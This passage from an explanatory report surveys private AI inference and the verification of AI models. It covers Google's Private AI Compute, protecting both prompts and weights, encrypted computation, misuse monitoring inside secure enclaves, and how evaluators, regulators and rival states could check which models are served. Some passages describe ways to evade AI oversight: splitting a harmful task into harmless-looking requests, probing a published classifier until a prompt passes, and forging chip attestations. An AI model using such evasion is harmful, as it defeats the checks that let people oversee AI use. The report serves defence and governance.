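The phone thus relies on Google to compare the measurements. Anderson and colleagues point out that Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that copied users' data. They conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google itself. They consider this weakness unavoidable, because Google also designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the chips. Still, changes to the software would be harder to hide if the phone compared the measurements with a public log.

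Google also published a ledger with a hash of each program the servers use, though a hash alone doesn't show what a program does. Google acknowledged the threat of undetectable changes and planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software. Pixel owners can already see in their network logs when their phone uses the service.

The audit took ten consultants 100 person-days, but it excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform on which the virtual machines run. The consultants found that timing might reveal which user had sent a request through the relay, and rated the flaw hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes matching requests to users difficult. The consultants also found ways to overload parts of the service, and a weakness in the software that sets up encrypted sessions.

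On 23 September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a planned memory for Private AI Compute that would carry context between sessions and devices. Until then, the service had erased everything at the end of each task. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) explains that each user will have an encrypted database whose keys stay on the user's devices. When the model needs the data, the device will open an encrypted connection to an enclave. The enclave will temporarily decrypt the data, answer the request, save any new context and encrypt everything again.

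The keys protect the database while nobody is using it. During a request, the enclave holds the data in readable form, so a flaw there could expose months of context instead of one prompt. This makes the phone's check of the server software more important. Help Net Security reports that Google also published an updated brief, the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software. It also reports that devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If the phone itself compares the server's software with the record, Google will have closed much of the gap with Apple.

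Companies that sell models to businesses have begun to make similar promises. The Canadian developer Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data in its confidential service (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere plans to release the software that serves the model, so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export anything. Until then, customers have to take much of the promise on trust.

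### A plan to protect prompts and weights together

The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats the secrecy of prompts and the secrecy of weights as separate goals, and a system can meet one without the other. For example, a provider might decrypt the doctor's prompt at the edge of its network, then forward it to a model in a TEE. The operator could then read the patient's history, even though the TEE would protect the weights. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, likewise warns that a private chat service must protect messages along their whole route, not only in the CPU and GPU.

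To protect both the prompts and the weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a general-purpose program that runs inside the TEE and contains no secrets of its own. A key server releases the key to the encrypted weights only after checking the program's attestation, and the user's software makes a similar check before sending the prompt. Since the program handles both parties' secrets, both need to be able to inspect its source code and confirm that the running version matches it.

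The paper compares three places to keep the key to the weights:

- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient choice, but someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud provider could bypass the rules as well.
- **A server that the model owner runs.** This takes control away from the cloud provider. The owner has to build a secure key server, though, and verify attestations correctly.
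- **The TEE itself.** The key never leaves the protected environment, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. This is hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep the key.

For the riskiest models, the owner could keep the key server offline except when a model needs to start. The owner also has to withdraw old versions of the program's permission to obtain the key. Otherwise, an attacker could start a genuine old version with a known flaw, let it obtain the key, and use the flaw to steal the weights. The owner needs to guard encrypted copies of the weights too, since a thief could keep them until someone breaks the encryption or steals the key.

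This is a reference design with a list of risks, not a security review of a finished service. Anthropic described its own related system as early research. Pattern Labs now operates as Irregular. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It describes Anthropic as only likely to be working on one, so the forecast is not evidence that a launch is close.

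In September 2026, another company, OPAQUE, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that lets a model's owner specify which hardware and software may decrypt its weights, and withdraw access later. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they use made-up attestation evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the software follows the protocol but does not show that a particular machine is secure. The standard also cannot distinguish a genuine processor from an attacker with a key stolen through a physical attack.

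### Computing on a prompt that the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption is one of two cryptographic methods that could hide the prompt without trusted hardware. The doctor's software encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The provider adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without seeing the patient's history, and the doctor's software decrypts the result. The provider still needs the weights, usually in readable form, so the method suits a model owner with its own machines better than one that rents them.

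Multi-party computation divides the work among several companies so that no single company can read the prompt. Suppose one number in the prompt is 7 and the model multiplies it by a weight of 5. Working modulo 101, the doctor's software could split 7 into 58 and 50, because they add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101. It sends one number to each of two companies, and each number looks random on its own. The first company multiplies 58 by 5 and gets 88 modulo 101, and the second multiplies 50 by 5 and gets 48. The doctor's software adds the results to get 136, which is 35 modulo 101, the same as 7 × 5. Multiplying two hidden numbers, as a model's attention step does, is harder because the companies have to exchange messages. If the companies pool their numbers, they can read the prompt.

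Both methods are far too slow for a large model. Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times as much computation as the simple tasks these methods can handle, such as producing a digital signature. Even with a small model, the two-computer method that Pal and colleagues tested in 2026 took 38 minutes to produce a 100-token reply.

Homomorphic encryption is more promising for smaller tasks. A spam filter, for example, can be a tiny fraction of the size of a chatbot, so the extra computation matters less. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents HEIR, an open-source compiler that helps developers run AI models on encrypted data. Kun mentions spam and virus detection as features that a provider cannot offer when end-to-end encryption hides the data from it.

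### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

Providers have a reason to want readable prompts, since they look for customers who use a model to commit fraud, write malicious software or plan violence. Critics of private inference object that a provider can't stop these customers if it can't see their prompts.

One answer is to run the checks inside the TEE, as Private AI Compute already does for replies. Anderson and colleagues describe a group of servers, also in enclaves, that examine each reply for violations of Google's policies and for copyrighted text before the user receives it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses wider use of this approach. Since confidential virtual machines run general applications, a provider could move an existing misuse classifier into one without rewriting it.

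An automatic check can refuse a dangerous request, but it can't replace an investigation. Someone planning a cyberattack might divide the work into dozens of harmless-looking questions, and a service that deletes each request and hides who sent it, as PCC does, can't connect them. The provider's staff also can't read a flagged prompt to check whether the classifier was right, so its mistakes are hard to correct. Google's brief describes a partial remedy for services that need statistics, in which a TEE combines data from many users and releases only anonymous totals. Google could learn from these totals that a filter was firing more often, but not which customer was responsible.

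The provider could let the TEE report suspicious users, with or without their prompts. Privacy would depend on the reporting rule. A rule covering only requests for nerve agents would hardly affect the doctor, but a broad rule about drugs could send patients' histories to the provider's staff. Users would need to inspect the classifier and everything it can send out. But publishing the classifier would let attackers test prompts against a private copy until they found wording that passed. If the provider keeps it secret, an auditor could examine it for the users, who would then have to trust the auditor.

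## When the checker does not trust the chipmaker

An auditor who vouches for a model needs to know that the provider keeps serving that model. Regulators that approve models and states that have agreed with a rival to limit them have the same problem. All of them need evidence from a company or government that may want to mislead them, and they usually cannot get a copy of the weights. Whether attestation is good enough depends on who made the chips and which government that company answers to.

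### The outside evaluator

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities. The developer has to show the evaluator, and anyone who relies on the results, that the test answers came from the same weights as the replies the public gets. The developer wants to keep the weights secret. The evaluator may also want to keep its questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass.

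With proofs, the evaluator can publish the model's commitment alongside its results, and customers can check the replies they receive against it. The evaluator should not rely only on proofs made for its official tests, since the provider could use the tested model for those and a different one for everybody else. It can also open an ordinary customer account and check the replies it gets there. Because proving every reply takes so much computation, the evaluator would ask for proofs of a random sample.

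A proof does not hide the evaluator's questions from the provider. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect both the questions and the weights, provided that both sides have inspected the program that runs the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting out only a very small result, such as "pass" or "fail", so that the evaluator cannot use its questions to extract the weights. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such tests might contain classified data.

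This kind of evaluator mainly has to guard against the developer, so it may be reasonable to accept having to trust Intel or NVIDIA if that keeps the questions secret.

### The regulator

Suppose a health regulator approves three models for summarising patients' histories, and providers must show that every summary comes from one of them. Enter.co's *FlashProve* describes how a regulator could demand proofs of this without seeing a company's weights or hardware. The regulator could publish a cryptographic commitment to each model's weights, and the doctor's software could reject any summary that lacks a valid proof against one of these commitments. The regulator would not need to see any patient's history, because the doctor's software does the checking.

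This works only for customers whose software requires a proof. A provider could sell unproved summaries to other clinics or use an unapproved model internally. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that testing public AI products would not reveal private uses such as a disinformation campaign or a cyberattack. A regulator that wants to enforce the rule everywhere also needs to inspect data centres and hear from staff who know what the company runs. Within its own country, it can usually get the legal powers to do so.

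A regulator has little reason to fear that its own government will force a chipmaker to deceive it. The risk is greater for a European regulator that relies on American chips.

### The rival state

Baker and colleagues consider agreements between states, such as one to test powerful models for risks to international security before deploying them widely. Each government would have to show the other that it and its companies were complying, but it would also want to protect its companies' weights and training methods, its citizens' data and probably its military uses of AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

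*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* addresses the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together to cheat. The government demanding the evidence may also be trying to steal the other side's secrets. A chipmaker's signature may then come from one of the parties under suspicion.

### The argument against attested hardware

The argument has three premises:

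1. Every attestation depends on keys that a chipmaker controls.
2. Only a few companies make the chips, and those companies answer to governments.
3. A government could force one of them to help produce a false attestation.

If all three are true, a checker cannot rely on attestation alone against a government with power over the chipmaker.

Supporters of attested hardware accept that it relies on the manufacturer's keys. The certificate chains for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA processors all end in the manufacturer's own root, and *AViD Workshop 2026* lists the designer, the manufacturer and their handling of keys among the things a user has to trust.

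Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, call the small number of chip suppliers a liability for international verification, because trust cannot rest on any single firm's supply chain. Governments already constrain these firms. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries.

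The evidence for government compulsion is weaker. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual developer points to national security letters, which are US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023, so secret demands are routine, but the developer cites no case of a government using one to obtain a chipmaker's signing keys. US law limits the letters to certain customer records, such as billing details, so a demand for signing keys would probably need a different legal power.

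The developer also argues that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root key material for every processor they ship, because they need it to set up the chips. A government with those keys and a cloud operator's help in intercepting traffic could defeat the TEE. The developer calls this part of the argument speculative. Sharemind's account of SGX describes Intel keeping a copy of each processor's root provisioning key, but that does not establish what Intel keeps for its current processors, or what AMD keeps.

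The argument holds even if this conjecture is false, because a chipmaker needs a working certification key to certify keys for new processors. A government could order it to certify a key that belongs to no real processor, and whoever held that key could sign a quote with any measurements. A client that accepted only processors on a cloud company's register would reject the quote, unless the same government had also compelled the cloud company.

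A government could also have a backdoor built into chips before they leave the factory, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the published design under a microscope. *A system overview* is less hopeful, citing researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that control how its silicon conducts, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Baker and colleagues, however, cite earlier work suggesting that inspectors might detect some sabotage of this kind.

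### Witnesses, several vendors and the price of disclosure

Defenders of confidential computing reply that compulsion is risky for everyone involved. The Ritual developer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines before moving to Apple. Glaze does not think the technology can free users from having to trust the host. In Glaze's view, its purpose is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and a company that stole from its customers could lose a multi-billion-dollar business because of one whistleblower.

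This reply is persuasive for ordinary customers. A cloud company that receives a secret demand can copy the doctor's prompts with its usual tools if there is no TEE, but with a TEE it needs a key from the chipmaker, a physical attack or altered software. Each of these involves more people and gives them more to hide. But a gag order makes witnesses less likely to speak, and forging one certificate might take only a few employees. The Ritual developer adds that the commercial argument holds for one cloud company under one legal system and may not apply elsewhere. A government that is cheating on a treaty may care little about a chipmaker's sales. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes between states, but say it is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

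A checker can also demand evidence from more than one manufacturer, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers. This protects against one corrupt or careless company, but it protects less against the US government, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American.

Vendors from rival countries would be harder to compel together. Baker and colleagues note that China's Huawei has also worked on confidential computing for AI chips. A checker could run the same prompt on American and Chinese machines and investigate any difference between the replies. But the Ritual developer points out that adding machines strengthens integrity, since one honest machine is enough to expose a false reply, but weakens confidentiality, since any dishonest machine could leak a secret.

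Suppose a checker compares replies from machines made by three chipmakers, and each chipmaker independently has a 10% chance of being under a government's control. A false reply goes unnoticed only if all three are compromised and their machines give the same false reply, so the chance of this is at most 0.1%. But if every machine holds the weights, the chance that at least one chipmaker could leak them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Multi-party computation would prevent this by splitting the data so that no single machine can read it, but it is far too slow for large models.

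**Building a chip that both sides trust.** Harack (2025) is more optimistic about hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* includes two approaches to verifiable confidential computing in its survey of workable ways to check an agreement. Baker and colleagues think security features in AI chips could eventually provide strong evidence, but expect evasion to remain possible until research advances considerably. If existing chips proved inadequate, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that specially designed chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Open designs would reduce dependence on a few vendors but take even longer, because countries would have to agree on them.

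*A system overview* recommends that researchers largely give up on building AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides would accept, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### What proofs add, and the models they miss

The checker can verify a proof on a computer from its own suppliers, so it does not have to trust the other side's hardware. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, though FlashProve's proofs do not hide the architecture, which a state might want to protect too.

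However, a proof shows only that a particular reply came from a committed model. The provider could still be running other models. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and attaches a valid proof to every reply from its approved model. If serving and proving those replies takes 7,000 chips, the proofs give no information about what the other 3,000 are doing. The state may also have a second, undeclared data centre.

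Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking an agreement into four parts. The table compares what proofs of inference and attested chips could contribute to each.

| What the checker needs to know | Proofs of inference | Attested chips, if the checker trusts them |
|---|---|---|
| The declared model produced the declared replies | Yes | Yes |
| The declared model meets the agreed rules | Only for tests based on its replies | Yes, if the tests run inside a TEE |
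| Declared data centres do no undeclared work | No | Possibly, if every chip must log all its work |
| No undeclared data centres exist | No | Possibly, if chips refuse to run without approval |

Attested chips could therefore cover more of the agreement than proofs, but only for a checker that trusts the chipmakers. The logs would have to be impossible to switch off or delete, and chips that refuse unapproved work would have to resist tampering by an owner who could take them apart. Baker and colleagues describe both as unsolved technical problems. Whoever grants approval could also shut down another country's AI, so the paper discusses requiring several parties to agree.

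Anthropic suggests only that proofs could be one of several tools for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements. A proof that an approved model wrote a reply cannot rule out that the model's developer has trained a more powerful one.

Finding undeclared models requires evidence from outside the proof. Baker and colleagues propose measuring a data centre's power use and comparing it with the work its owner has declared. They would combine this with inspections, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes tracking chips from the factory, so that a state cannot collect enough for a secret data centre. These methods suit large operations better than small ones. Baker and colleagues focus on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and acknowledge that a dangerous model might need far less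 computing power to run.

*A system overview* describes a way to check individual requests without a chip that both sides trust:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables hash all the traffic, and both states store the hashes.
2. The checking state later picks some hashes at random.
3. The other state feeds the matching traffic into a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
4. Each state's own computers rerun the requests and check whether the model and its use were permitted.
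5. The result leaves the facility only if the computers agree, over a cable that both states monitor.

The hashes cover all traffic on the monitored cables, so an undeclared model that answers requests over them would leave a record, but one in a hidden data centre would not. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility, but the network devices would still be necessary.

Any such system will sometimes raise a false alarm. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a random fault in a memory chip. Proofs have a similar problem, because an honest reply from a floating-point server can fail a strict integer-based test. Treating every failure as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing failures as technical faults would let a cheat use the same excuse. *A system overview* therefore recommends testing for the common causes of false alarms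 before the system goes into use. It also recommends agreeing in advance on a procedure under which a state discloses progressively more until both sides can tell an error from a deliberate breach.
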